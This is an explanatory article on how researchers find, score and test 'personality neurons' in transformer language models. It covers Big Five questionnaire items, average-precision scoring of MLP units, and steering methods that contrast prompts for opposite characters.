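# Personality neurons in language models: how they are found, tested and named

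## What are a personality construct and a neuron?

A personality neuron is a unit inside a language model whose activity tracks a personality trait, such as extraversion, that psychologists measure with questionnaires. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. As it runs, it turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer after layer. Some researchers search for numbers that rise with a particular trait, then change them to see how the model's output changes. Harada and Hamada (2026) did such a search in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, using the statements of a standard personality questionnaire. Whether the neurons they found are closely related to extraverted or agreeable behaviour is a separate and harder question, and the answer depends on what psychologists mean by a trait and what counts as a neuron.

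### Constructs and the Big Five

A construct is a property that psychologists infer from evidence because they can't observe it directly. Extraversion is a construct, which we might infer from seeing someone talk to strangers at a party or hearing them say that they enjoy parties. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They added that people who have the attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y with some probability. So when we call someone extraverted, we are also making claims about their behaviour outside the test.

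The Big Five, the most widely used set of personality constructs, was derived from dictionary words. This approach rests on what psychologists call the lexical hypothesis, that people will have coined words for the differences between them that matter most in daily life. John, Naumann and Soto (2008) trace the history in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 English terms that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. About 4,500 of them named stable traits (sociable, aggressive), while others named passing states (afraid, rejoicing), judgments of a person's worth, or physical characteristics. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell reduced the trait terms to 35 variables, mainly because the statistical methods of the time could not handle more.

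The statistical method was factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations among many ratings. If raters who call someone talkative also tend to call that person assertive and energetic, one dimension can stand in for all three words. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed data from eight samples and found five recurring factors. The number five might have reflected Cattell's choice of variables, so in 1990 Lewis Goldberg had people rate themselves on 1,710 trait adjectives, and he found the same five factors.

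The Big Five traits are Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Neuroticism and Openness. "Big" refers to their breadth, since each summarises many narrower characteristics. Each trait also has two ends, or poles. For Extraversion, Goldberg's *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* contrasts talkativeness, assertiveness and activity with silence, passivity and reserve. The traits describe how people differ from one another, and their derivation doesn't guarantee that language models differ in the same ways.

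### How the BFI-2 measures them

Harada and Hamada took their statements from the Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2), which Soto and John published in 2017 in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*. It has 60 items, short statements that complete the phrase "I am someone who...". Respondents rate each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Each trait has 12 items, divided into three narrower facets of four items each, for 15 facets in all. Soto and John also renamed two of the traits. Neuroticism became Negative Emotionality, because "neurotic" still suggests illness in everyday speech, and Openness became Open-Mindedness, because people outside psychology tended to take it for sociability.

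Half the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts towards a low score. The table gives one ordinary and one reverse-keyed item per trait. The wording follows EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2*, a page in a library of survey measures, and the keying follows LCBC-UiO (2023), a research group's questionnaire documentation.

| Trait | Facets | Ordinary item | Reverse-keyed item |
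|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociability, Assertiveness, Energy Level | Is outgoing, sociable | Tends to be quiet |
| Agreeableness | Compassion, Respectfulness, Trust | Is compassionate, has a soft heart | Tends to find fault with others |
| Conscientiousness | Organization, Productiveness, Responsibility | Is dependable, steady | Tends to be lazy |
| Negative Emotionality | Anxiety, Depression, Emotional Volatility | Worries a lot | Is relaxed, handles stress well |
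| Open-Mindedness | Intellectual Curiosity, Aesthetic Sensitivity, Creative Imagination | Is curious about many different things | Has little creativity |

Researchers score a reverse-keyed item by subtracting the rating from six. Someone who rates "Is outgoing, sociable" 5 and "Tends to be quiet" 2 earns 5 and 4 points towards Extraversion. Mixing ordinary and reversed items is meant to cancel out acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement. With equal numbers of each, a respondent who marks 4 for everything earns 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, which averages to the midpoint of 3.

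A good questionnaire is reliable, meaning that it measures consistently. In Soto and John's validation samples, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly the items on one scale correlate with each other, ranged from .83 to .90 for the five traits. When 110 students retook the test eight weeks later, the correlations between their two sets of scores ranged from .76 to .84.

A scale also needs validity, which means that it measures the construct in its title. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. We can be more confident that it measures anxiety if the scores also correlate with other people's ratings of tenseness and with an existing anxiety scale, and show almost no relation to vocational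 aims or social class. For the BFI-2, Soto and John asked people who knew 184 of the students well to rate them. Self-ratings and peer ratings of the same trait correlated between .42 and .69, with an average of .56, while correlations between mismatched traits averaged .11 in absolute value. So a person's answers are related to something that friends and partners can see. This is evidence about people, so a language model's answers to the same items would have to be validated separately.

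### Inside a transformer layer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), which then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as having two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes the vector at each position separately. Both parts read from the vector and add their output back to it. The residual stream is this running sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

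The neurons in question sit inside the MLP block. Many recent models use a gated version of it, which Shazeer introduced in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020):

$$h = (\sigma(xW_1) \odot xW_3)\,W_2$$

Here $x$ is the block's input vector, and $h$ is what the block adds to the residual stream. $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ are matrices learned in training, $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The expression in the outer brackets is the hidden layer, and a neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of it.

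For neuron $j$, column $j$ of $W_1$ combines with $x$ to give one number, the gate's input. The function $\sigma$ is usually SiLU, $\sigma(g) = g/(1+e^{-g})$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones towards zero. For example, it turns 2 into 1.76 and −2 into −0.24. Column $j$ of $W_3$ combines with $x$ to give a second number, which multiplies the output of $\sigma$. The product then scales row $j$ of $W_2$, and the block adds the result to the residual stream.

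Neurons are a reasonable place to look for meaning because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate of the hidden layer separately, so rotating that layer would change the model's output. There is no good reason to look at single coordinates in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior, so its individual coordinates have no special status. Even in the hidden layer, a neuron may not have a single meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things.

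"Activation" can refer to more than one of the numbers in the formula. Harada and Hamada use the pre-activation, which in a gated block most naturally means entry $j$ of $xW_1$, before $\sigma$ is applied. They record its value once per questionnaire statement, at the final token. In *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) compute the share of tokens, across all the text the model generates, for which entry $j$ of $\sigma(xW_1)$ is above zero. SiLU never changes the sign of its input, so this is the same as checking whether entry $j$ of $xW_1$ is above zero, and both studies therefore rely on the same underlying quantity. Both also use Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct as their main model.

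Neither measure includes the factor from $W_3$, so activation alone is a poor guide to how a neuron affects the output. A neuron can count as highly active but add almost nothing to the stream because that factor is close to zero. The factor can also be positive for one text and negative for another, so the same high activation can push the stream in opposite directions.

### Probes and interventions

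A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to recover a label from a model's internal activations. Harada and Hamada train one for each layer. It takes the residual stream at the final token and outputs a probability for each of the five traits. Because they have only 60 statements, they train the probe on 59, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for every statement. If the probe does well, that layer contains information about the traits that a linear formula can extract. However, the probe is not part of the model, and the model may not use that information.

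In an intervention, a researcher tests whether the model uses certain neurons by overwriting their activations while it runs and checking what changes downstream. Harada and Hamada boost a neuron by setting it to the 99th percentile of its own recorded values and suppress it by setting it to the 1st. Deng and colleagues raise the activations of neurons associated with the pole they want and cap those of the opposing neurons at zero. A downstream change is evidence that the neurons have a causal effect on whatever the researcher measured, which may be a probe's output, a one-word answer from the model, or a paragraph of free text. An effect on one of these may not carry over to the others.

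### What a neuron might track

Suppose a neuron activates strongly on "Is outgoing, sociable" and "Is talkative" and weakly on statements about tidiness or worry. This pattern alone doesn't show that the neuron is an extraversion neuron, because at least three different facts could explain it.

A neuron may track text about a trait. A model can tell statements about sociability from statements about tidiness without being sociable itself. Harada and Hamada study this ability to recognise constructs, which they distinguish from how a model behaves. They give the model a statement and ask which of the five traits it belongs to. They label both "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet" as Extraversion, since both are about that trait.

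The neuron may instead track the trait in text that the model writes. A model asked about a free weekend can answer like someone who would spend it with friends or like someone who would rather spend it alone. Deng and colleagues prompt the model to answer as opposite characters and look for neurons that fire more often for one than for the other. This method captures how the model plays a character when instructed to, and the same model can play both characters within a minute.

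A lasting tendency of the model would be a way of answering that appears without any instruction to play a part and persists across topics, wordings and conversations. This comes closest to what psychologists mean by a trait. John and colleagues report research in which people thought of traits as stable, long-lasting and internally caused. Before attributing a trait to someone, people wanted to see it more often and in a wider range of situations than they did for a passing state. A neuron for such a tendency would have to predict how the model behaves across many situations in which nobody has assigned it a character.

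A person can recognise or display a trait without having it. A shy actor, for example, can pick out descriptions of extraverts and play one on stage. Recognising and displaying a trait may also be separate in language models. Harada and Hamada's probes reach high accuracy about a fifth of the way through the layers, whereas earlier work on personas in generated responses found the clearest signals in the middle and upper layers. Harada and Hamada attribute this difference mainly to recognising a trait versus displaying one. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is at most suggestive because it comes from separate experiments with different tasks.

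### From the sentiment neuron to personality

The idea that a single unit might carry such a recognisable property owes much to an OpenAI paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict each next byte of text. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, which processes text step by step and updates a hidden state, in this case one of 4,096 units. The training used no sentiment labels, yet one unit closely tracked sentiment. A simple threshold on that unit classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

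The unit tracked sentiment in existing text and also affected the sentiment of text the network wrote. When Radford and colleagues fixed its value at +1, the network wrote favourable reviews, and at −1 it wrote unfavourable ones, although these sometimes kept a positive sentence. Personality is harder to check than the sentiment of a review, which is usually plain from the text and can be compared directly with a star rating. Psychologists developed construct validity because traits such as extraversion have no such direct check.

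Xavier Suau and colleagues extended the search to transformers in 2020 with "expert units", and Harada and Hamada use their method to score neurons. By then, researchers had moved from single units to large sets. Deng and colleagues identify around 20,000 neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Harada and Hamada intervene on the top 30% of units for each trait.

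## How is a neuron scored against questionnaire items?

### Expert units

Harada and Hamada took their scoring method from *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020), which treats every unit of a trained model as a classifier. To find units that detect football, for example, Suau and colleagues ran sentences through the model, recorded the number that each unit produced, and checked how well that number alone separated the sentences about football from the others. They didn't have to train a separate classifier. Because a model has hundreds of thousands of units, they expected that for most concepts a few units would do well, and they named these "expert units".

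They defined each of 1,641 concepts with 100 to 1,000 sentences that contained it and 100 to 1,000 that didn't. The sentences came from a dataset that gives the dictionary sense of one keyword per sentence. For 1,344 concepts, the negative sentences lacked the keyword. For the other 297, the negative sentences used the keyword in a different sense, so a unit had to distinguish, for example, a chair one sits on from a professor's chair.

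A unit produces one value per token, and sentences vary in length, so Suau and colleagues kept only the largest value in each sentence, which is called max-pooling. Harada and Hamada study only MLP neurons, but Suau and colleagues used the outputs of four linear layers in each block, two in the attention and two in the MLP. This gives 414,720 units in the large version of GPT-2. The MLP's hidden layer was the best place to find good units. In GPT-2 it had them for about 3.5 times as many concepts as the widest attention layer did, with only a third more units.

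The experts were rare. RoBERTa-L has 221,184 units, but the median word sense had 7 that scored at least 0.95 out of 1, and some concepts had none. When Suau and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.985 for the 297 concepts with ambiguous keywords, RoBERTa-L had an expert for only 15 of them.

They then tested whether the experts affect what a model writes. They gave GPT-2 the opening of their own abstract and forced the top 50 units for football, out of 414,720, to values typical of football sentences. The model wrote about a ball's "passing or shooting angle" and a skill coach, and it turned "TMs", the abstract's abbreviation for transformer models, into players who specialised in throwing and catching. This is a single passage, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it. Their bird example is more informative because it varies the number of units forced. With 40 units, a story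 that began "Once upon a time" had no birds in it. With 60 it had house sparrows, and with 200 it broke down into repeating the word "bird".

A year later, *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021) tested the ranking better by forcing different groups of 30 units in GPT-2 and measuring how often the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he". The top 30 units for the concept "man" had a larger effect than any lower-ranked or random group tested. But the effect rose again for some groups around rank 100, so the score had ranked some useful units too low.

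GPT-2 and RoBERTa date from 2019 and are far less capable than current models, but the scoring method has stayed in use much longer than they have.

### Average precision

The score is average precision, or AP. To compute it for one neuron, we rank all the texts by the neuron's activation, highest first. We then go down the list, and each time we reach a positive example we note the precision, meaning the share of texts so far that are positive. AP is the mean of those values, which is also how the Stanford NLP Group defines it for search engines, where the positives are the relevant documents. If there are $P$ positives and the $i$-th of them sits at rank $r_i$, then

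$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

Suppose we have ten statements, three of which are about Extraversion, and a neuron ranks those three first, second and fifth. At rank 1 the precision is 1/1. At rank 2 it is 2/2. At rank 5 we have seen three positives in five statements, so it is 3/5. The AP is therefore

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 3/5}{3} = 0.87$$

A neuron that ranked the three positive statements first, second and third would get an AP of 1. The worst possible ranking, with those statements in the last three places, still gets 0.22, so an AP well above zero may mean very little.

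Papers often describe AP as the area under the precision-recall curve, where recall is the share of all positives found so far. The documentation for *average_precision_score*, in the Python library scikit-learn, accordingly defines AP as the average of the precision at each threshold, weighted by the increase in recall. Each positive raises recall by $1/P$, so the two formulas agree when no scores are tied.

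AP depends most on the top of the list. A neuron that ranks the three Extraversion statements 1st, 2nd and 10th gets 0.77, even though it ranks one of them last, while a neuron that ranks them 3rd, 4th and 5th gets 0.48.

The main alternative is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative. It reverses the order of those two neurons, giving the first 0.67 and the second 0.71. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) switched to AUROC to find neurons that respond to toxic comments, using 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences. They preferred it because a random ranking averages 0.5 whatever the share of positives, whereas its average AP depends on that share. With 12 positives among 60 items, as in the BFI-2, a random ranking's average AP is 0.25.

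Chance-level average precision (AP) equals the share of positive sentences in the dataset. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, so chance is about 0.29, and a neuron with an AP of 0.4 is positively associated with the concept. The paper, however, treats 0.5 as the dividing line between positive and negative association.

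*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) also provides a good argument for AP. It tested 18 ways of scoring how well a label describes a neuron by randomly making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. The area under the precision-recall curve, which AP estimates, was one of only five scores to pass both tests, and AUROC failed. If a neuron ranks all 12 Extraversion items in the BFI-2 above the other 48, its AP and AUROC are both 1. Removing the Extraversion label from six of those items at random lowers AP to about 0.60 but AUROC only to 0.94, so AP is much more sensitive to a label that covers only part of what the neuron responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing these tests as necessary for a reliable score, but not sufficient.

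### Scoring neurons on the BFI-2

Harada and Hamada replaced Suau's sentences with the 60 items of the BFI-2. Each item is already labeled with a trait, and the questionnaire's official page, Colby Personality Lab's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, has a list of the items by trait and facet. For each trait, its 12 items are the positives and the 48 items from the other four traits are the negatives, so every neuron gets five AP scores, one per trait.

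Harada and Hamada put each questionnaire item in a fixed prompt that describes the model as a classifier and requires it to answer with exactly one label from a list of traits. The prompt gives the list, then the item, then the list again with the same instruction. They record every MLP neuron's pre-activation at the final token of each of the 60 prompts. For each neuron, they rank the prompts by that value and compute average precision (AP).

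In a model of this kind, each token has access only to the text before it, so only the final token can draw on the whole input. But the second list of labels comes after the statement. If Harada and Hamada count the final token from the end of the full prompt, as their template suggests, they read the neurons when the model is about to answer, several words after "Is talkative". A neuron could have a high value there because it carries information about sociability or because it helps to produce the word "Extraversion", and its AP would be the same either way.

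Harada and Hamada use Llama-3-8B-Instruct for their detailed work on neurons and interventions. They also test Gemma-7b-it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 to check whether the general trends hold in other models, and three smaller models, Gemma-2b-it, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to compare sizes within a family. All seven models were released in 2023 or 2024. The comparisons across models mostly concern the probes, so the findings about individual neurons are largely limited to Llama 3.

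### Which neurons get a high score

To get an AP of 1 for Extraversion, a neuron's activation must be higher for all 12 Extraversion items than for any other item. Six of those items are reverse-keyed, so the activation must be high for both "Is outgoing, sociable" and "Tends to be quiet".

A neuron that tracks how extraverted the described person is would activate most for the six statements about outgoing people, least for the six about quiet people, and somewhere in between for statements about tidiness or worry. Its AP would be only 0.58, because half of the positives would be at the bottom of the list. A neuron that responds to the topic of sociability and energy, whether the statement describes an outgoing or a quiet person, would score much higher. The selection procedure therefore favours neurons that track which trait a statement is about over neurons that track the level of the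 trait. This suits a study of recognition, but it makes the short name "Extraversion neuron" misleading, because many readers would expect a neuron with that name to track the level.

A neuron that responds to only one facet of a trait can also score fairly well. Suppose a neuron ranks the four Sociability items first and orders the other 56 at random. Its ordering carries no information about assertiveness or energy level, which make up the other two thirds of the scale, but it still scores about 0.55 on average, more than double the chance level. Whether such a neuron is selected depends on how far down the ranking of neurons the cut-off is.

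Neurons whose activation falls for a trait are left out entirely. If a neuron is reliably low for Extraversion items and high for the rest, its AP is close to the minimum, although its activation is just as informative. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, found that this can leave out a lot. They used AP to find neurons for six languages, selecting the 1,000 with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. Then they fixed these neurons at their typical values for a target language and let the model write freely. In a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, the share of texts in the target language rose from 12.3% without intervention to 55.0% with the top neurons, 59.5% with the bottom neurons, and 92.7% with both.

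Language is a much more obvious property of a text than personality, so the figures may not transfer. But in that model the bottom of the ranking was as useful as the top, and Harada and Hamada use only the top. Other researchers have dealt with this by changing the score. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) uses a correlation ratio, which is high whether a neuron's activation rises or falls for the target language. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores neurons by AUROC and lists some with scores close to 0 as well as some close to 1. One listed neuron, whose description mentions tokens such as "largest" and "biggest", has a perfect score of 1.000 for size.

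### Cut-offs and sample size

Having ranked the neurons, Harada and Hamada need to decide how many to keep. They use a different cut-off for each analysis. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total, which gives an idea of the sizes involved:

| Cut-off for each trait | Neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 in the whole model | 1,000 (0.2%) | Finding which layers the neurons are in |
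| Top 10% | About 45,900 | Measuring how far the sets for different traits overlap |
| Top 30% of one layer | About 4,300 | Intervening on the probe |
| Top 30% of the whole model | About 137,600 | Intervening on the model's one-word answer |

"The Extraversion neurons" are a different set in different parts of the study. The layer positions are for the top 1,000 neurons. The intervention on the probe uses about four times as many, and the intervention on the model's answer uses more than a hundred times as many. That last set is 30% of the model's neurons, which is hard to call selective. With five traits at 30% each, the sets add up to 150% of the model, so some neurons must belong to more than one trait. The overlap figure doesn't show how much these sets share, because it uses the stricter 10% cut-off.

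Under Suau's threshold of 0.95, a concept has no experts if no unit in the model meets it. A cut-off by rank, by contrast, always returns the same number of neurons, however poor their scores, and would do so even for meaningless labels. Suau and colleagues also used ranks to choose which units to force, but they forced 50 units, or 0.012% of the model. Harada and Hamada's largest intervention covers a share about 2,500 times as large.

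The studies also differ in what they feed into the ranking:

| Study | Concepts | Positive and negative texts per concept | Value recorded for each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suau and colleagues | Word senses | 100–1,000 and 100–1,000 | Maximum over all tokens |
| Kojima and colleagues | Languages | 500 and 2,500 | Mean over all tokens |
| Harada and Hamada | Big Five traits | 12 and 48 | Value at the final token |

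Each way of pooling picks out a different kind of neuron. With the maximum, a neuron can get a perfect score by reacting to a single word, such as "goalkeeper", and to nothing else in the sentence. Kojima and colleagues switched to the mean because they wanted neurons that stay active throughout a text in French or German. Harada and Hamada use the value at the final token, which excludes a neuron that reacts to "sociable" and then stops responding. That is probably an advantage when looking for a trait rather than a word, but it makes the score depend entirely on what the model is doing at that one position.

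The number of examples is the bigger difference. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff said in their 2021 paper that their numbers were arbitrary, a compromise between computing time and the quality of the concept, and they didn't study the effect of changing them. Fedzechkina and colleagues studied this by drawing random sets of 100 to 500 positive sentences for everyday concepts and using each set to select expert neurons in GPT-2. They repeated this eight times, and the overlap between repeats was around 0.8, where 1 would mean identical sets of neurons. More positive sentences made the selection more stable, but the gains were small beyond 300, and they settled on 400.

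Even the smallest of those sets has eight times as many positives as a BFI-2 trait, which has only 12. With so few, a single item can visibly change the score. If one positive item drops from twelfth place to last in an otherwise perfect ranking, the AP falls from 1 to 0.93. One oddly worded item could therefore move a neuron into or out of the top 1,000.

In Harada and Hamada's defence, the 12 items are the complete scale, which psychologists designed to cover the trait with few statements, and the study is explicitly about constructs as a questionnaire defines them. On that reading, the items weren't drawn from a larger pool, so there is no sampling error.

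## How are neurons found by comparing answers in opposite characters?

Harada and Hamada recorded neurons while the model sorted statements about people. Researchers can also look for personality neurons by having the model answer questions in character. They tell it to be an extravert and ask it a question, then tell it to be an introvert and ask the same question, and look for neurons whose activity differs between the two. Deng and colleagues developed this approach for the Big Five and called it NPTI, short for neuron-based personality trait induction.

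### The questions and the characters

The comparison needs questions that extraverts and introverts would answer differently. Deng and colleagues thought "What do you usually do at the weekend?" was a poor question because people with different personalities may give superficially similar answers. They therefore built their own dataset, PersonalityBench, from the IPIP-NEO-300, a public-domain Big Five questionnaire with 300 items. The questionnaire has six facets for each trait, according to *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, while the BFI-2 has three. The questionnaire's Extraversion scale includes excitement-seeking and cheerfulness, which are not facets in the BFI-2, so the two studies use "extraversion" for slightly different constructs.

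Each instance in PersonalityBench pairs a description of a character with a situational question. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions in the second person ("You are an extraverted person who thrives in social settings"), using adjectives for the trait or, for its low pole, their opposites. Deng and colleagues edited the first ten descriptions by hand, one for each pole of each trait, and used them as examples for generating the rest.

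ChatGPT also wrote the questions. Each request was for ten scenarios of at least 100 words and included a facet, an example and a topic such as technology or the arts. Each scenario had to contain a dilemma, conflicting priorities or a hard choice. The questions could only be about what the respondent would feel or do, and could not include words like "excited" that would hint at an answer. ChatGPT then looked for flaws in each question and revised it.

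Deng and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between joining a group fitness class and exercising alone at home, a question derived from the questionnaire statement "Make friends easily" and the topic of travel and cultural exchange. In the extraverted character, the model answers that it is "all about that group fitness vibe". In the introverted one, it answers that it would rather stay at home, where it needn't worry about other people's opinions. The question has 21 words and nothing to do with travel, so it is probably a simplified example rather than one of the real questions.

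The finished dataset has 180,000 instances, about 36,000 per trait. Five students checked a sample of the questions. For each question, they described how people at the two poles of the trait would respond and judged whether their answers would differ. A majority thought they would for 90% of the Extraversion questions and 95% to 99% of the questions for the other traits. The questions are therefore good at drawing out a difference, as the method requires. They probably also make the difference larger than it would be in most conversations, so a neuron that separates the two characters here may do so less well in an ordinary exchange, such as a request for help with a spreadsheet.

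### Firing rates

The model answers the questions in both characters. For each neuron $j$, Deng and colleagues compute the share of generated tokens on which it fires, meaning that its value is above zero:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[\sigma(x_tW_1)_j > 0\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in all the answers for one pole, $x_t$ is the input to the MLP block at token $t$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Then they subtract the rate for the low pole from the rate for the high pole:

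$$\delta_j = p_j^{+} - p_j^{-}$$

A neuron goes in the set for the high pole if $\delta_j$ is above 0.10, and in the set for the low pole if $\delta_j$ is below −0.10. For example, a neuron that fires on 62% of tokens in the extraverted character and 45% in the introverted one has a $\delta_j$ of 0.17, so it counts as an extraversion neuron even though it fires often in both.

The firing rate measure comes from research on multilingual models. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) used it to find neurons that fire mainly for one or two languages. Because that study compared many languages, it used entropy to summarize how unevenly a neuron's firing was spread across them. A personality trait has only two poles here, so subtracting one firing rate from the other is enough.

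Deng and colleagues chose the threshold of 10 percentage points by trying several values and examining the text the model wrote after the intervention, not by using a statistical test. A lower threshold admitted more neurons, which made the trait more pronounced but the text less fluent. They settled on 10 points because fluency levelled off there while the trait was still strong. The size of each set is therefore a compromise for steering, not a natural boundary between personality neurons and the rest. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the same threshold but applied it separately to 30 topics of conversation.

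Counting how often a neuron fires does not measure how strongly it fires. A neuron with values around 2 in one character and around 0.5 in the other fires on every token in both, so its $\delta$ is zero. A neuron whose values differ between the characters but stay below zero in both also has a $\delta$ of zero. This may matter in practice, at least for languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports English neurons that work in their negative range and help the model switch away from English. A method that selects only for frequent firing misses these neurons.

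The formula also counts every generated token, even when the model plays the part badly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which uses opposite prompts to find directions in the residual stream, guards against this by scoring how strongly each answer expresses the trait. It drops traits for which too few pairs of prompts produced a large difference in score.

### Changing the neurons as the model writes

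To make the model more extraverted, Deng and colleagues raise the neurons in the high-pole set and switch off those in the low-pole set. If $n$ is a neuron's original value, the new value is

$$n' = \begin{cases} n + \gamma \cdot a_{95}\cdot f(\delta) & \text{for high-pole neurons}\\ \min(0, n) & \text{for low-pole neurons}\\ n & \text{for all others}\end{cases}$$

$$f(\delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(|\delta|-0.15)}}$$

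To make the model more introverted, the researchers swap the two sets. The constant $\gamma$ sets the overall strength, and $a_{95}$ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's activations, which scales the change to the values the neuron normally takes. The weight $f(\delta)$ is larger for neurons that differ more between the characters. It is 0.38 for a neuron that barely passes the threshold and 0.82 for one with a $\delta$ of 0.30.

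When Deng and colleagues removed the weight, trait scores hardly changed, but fluency fell for most traits. They suggest that neurons with small differences have less to do with personality and more to do with other things, such as fluent writing.

For the neuron with a $\delta$ of 0.17, the weight is

$$f(0.17) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2}} \approx 0.55$$

Deng and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the neuron's 95th percentile is 2.0, the method adds 1.4 × 2.0 × 0.55, or about 1.54, at every token. A value of 0.3 becomes 1.84, and a value of 1.0 becomes 2.54.

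That last value is above the 95th percentile. Deng and colleagues write that using the percentile keeps the change within each neuron's upper bounds, but their formula adds to the original value without capping the result. Once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.24, the added amount alone is larger than $a_{95}$, so even a neuron that started at zero ends up above its value on 95% of tokens. The intervention can push neurons well outside their usual range, where their behavior may not show what they do in ordinary use.

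Switching a neuron off is a milder intervention. It caps the neuron's value at zero, and since SiLU never returns less than about −0.28, the value stays between −0.28 and 0 and the neuron contributes little.

The effect of raising a neuron also depends on the factor from $W_3$, which can be positive or negative. The extra 1.54 may therefore push the stream in opposite directions at different tokens.

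### Neuron 12,975

Deng and colleagues show one selected neuron in detail, number 12,975 in layer 15, which is in the high-pole set for Agreeableness. They recorded its value at every token the model generated in answering related questions and drew a histogram for each character. Most of the values are above zero in the agreeable character, while most are below zero in the disagreeable one and cluster more tightly near zero.

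The tall, thin shape is probably due largely to SiLU. Deng and colleagues define a neuron's value as the output of $\sigma$. If they plotted that value, any neuron that is off most of the time will have a narrow peak between −0.28 and 0, whatever it responds to.

The change of sign is more interesting because the selection rule doesn't require it. This neuron is on for most tokens in one character and off for most tokens in the other. A neuron that fires on 95% of the agreeable character's tokens and 84% of the disagreeable character's would also qualify, despite being on for most tokens in both.

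Deng and colleagues compare neuron 12,975 to the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found in 2017, whose sign also matched a property of the text. The evidence for the sentiment unit was much stronger because Radford and colleagues tested it on individual film reviews. The histograms for neuron 12,975 pool the tokens of many answers, so they don't show how reliably its value could distinguish a single agreeable answer from a disagreeable one. They also cover only one of about 21,000 neurons in its set, and the others may separate the characters less clearly.

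### DPN-LE

Those 21,000 neurons are probably not all specific to agreeableness, and changing so many also makes the model worse at unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. In *DPN-LE* (short for dual personality neuron localization and editing), Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a much smaller set.

For each trait, they took the first 1,000 questions in PersonalityBench and combined every question with two random descriptions, one of a character high in the trait and one of a character low in it. This gave 1,000 pairs of contrasting prompts. The high and low descriptions came from separate pools of 80. If the dataset is sorted by facet or topic, the first 1,000 questions may cover only part of the trait.

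Zheng and colleagues then recorded each neuron's activation once per prompt, at the last token before the model starts its answer. They therefore contrast two characters without using the answers to select neurons. The prompts all end with the same words, so a neuron can't score well just because the extravert's answer has more exclamation marks. However, the neuron may be responding to the description the model has just read rather than to anything it is about to write. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) also contrasts opposite prompts at the final token, but to find learned features instead of neurons.

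The recorded value differs from NPTI's too. It is the neuron's entry in the full hidden layer, after the multiplication by the factor from $W_3$, so it is exactly the number that scales what the neuron adds to the residual stream. For each neuron, Zheng and colleagues compute the difference between its mean values for the two poles, and then divide by the typical spread within each pole to get Cohen's $d$:

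$$s_j = \bar{h}_j^{+} - \bar{h}_j^{-}, \qquad d_j = \frac{s_j}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{+}^2+\sigma_{-}^2)/2}}$$

Here $\sigma_{+}$ and $\sigma_{-}$ are the neuron's standard deviations over the high-pole and low-pole prompts. If a neuron averages 0.9 on extraverted prompts and 0.4 on introverted ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both, then $s$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 1.0.

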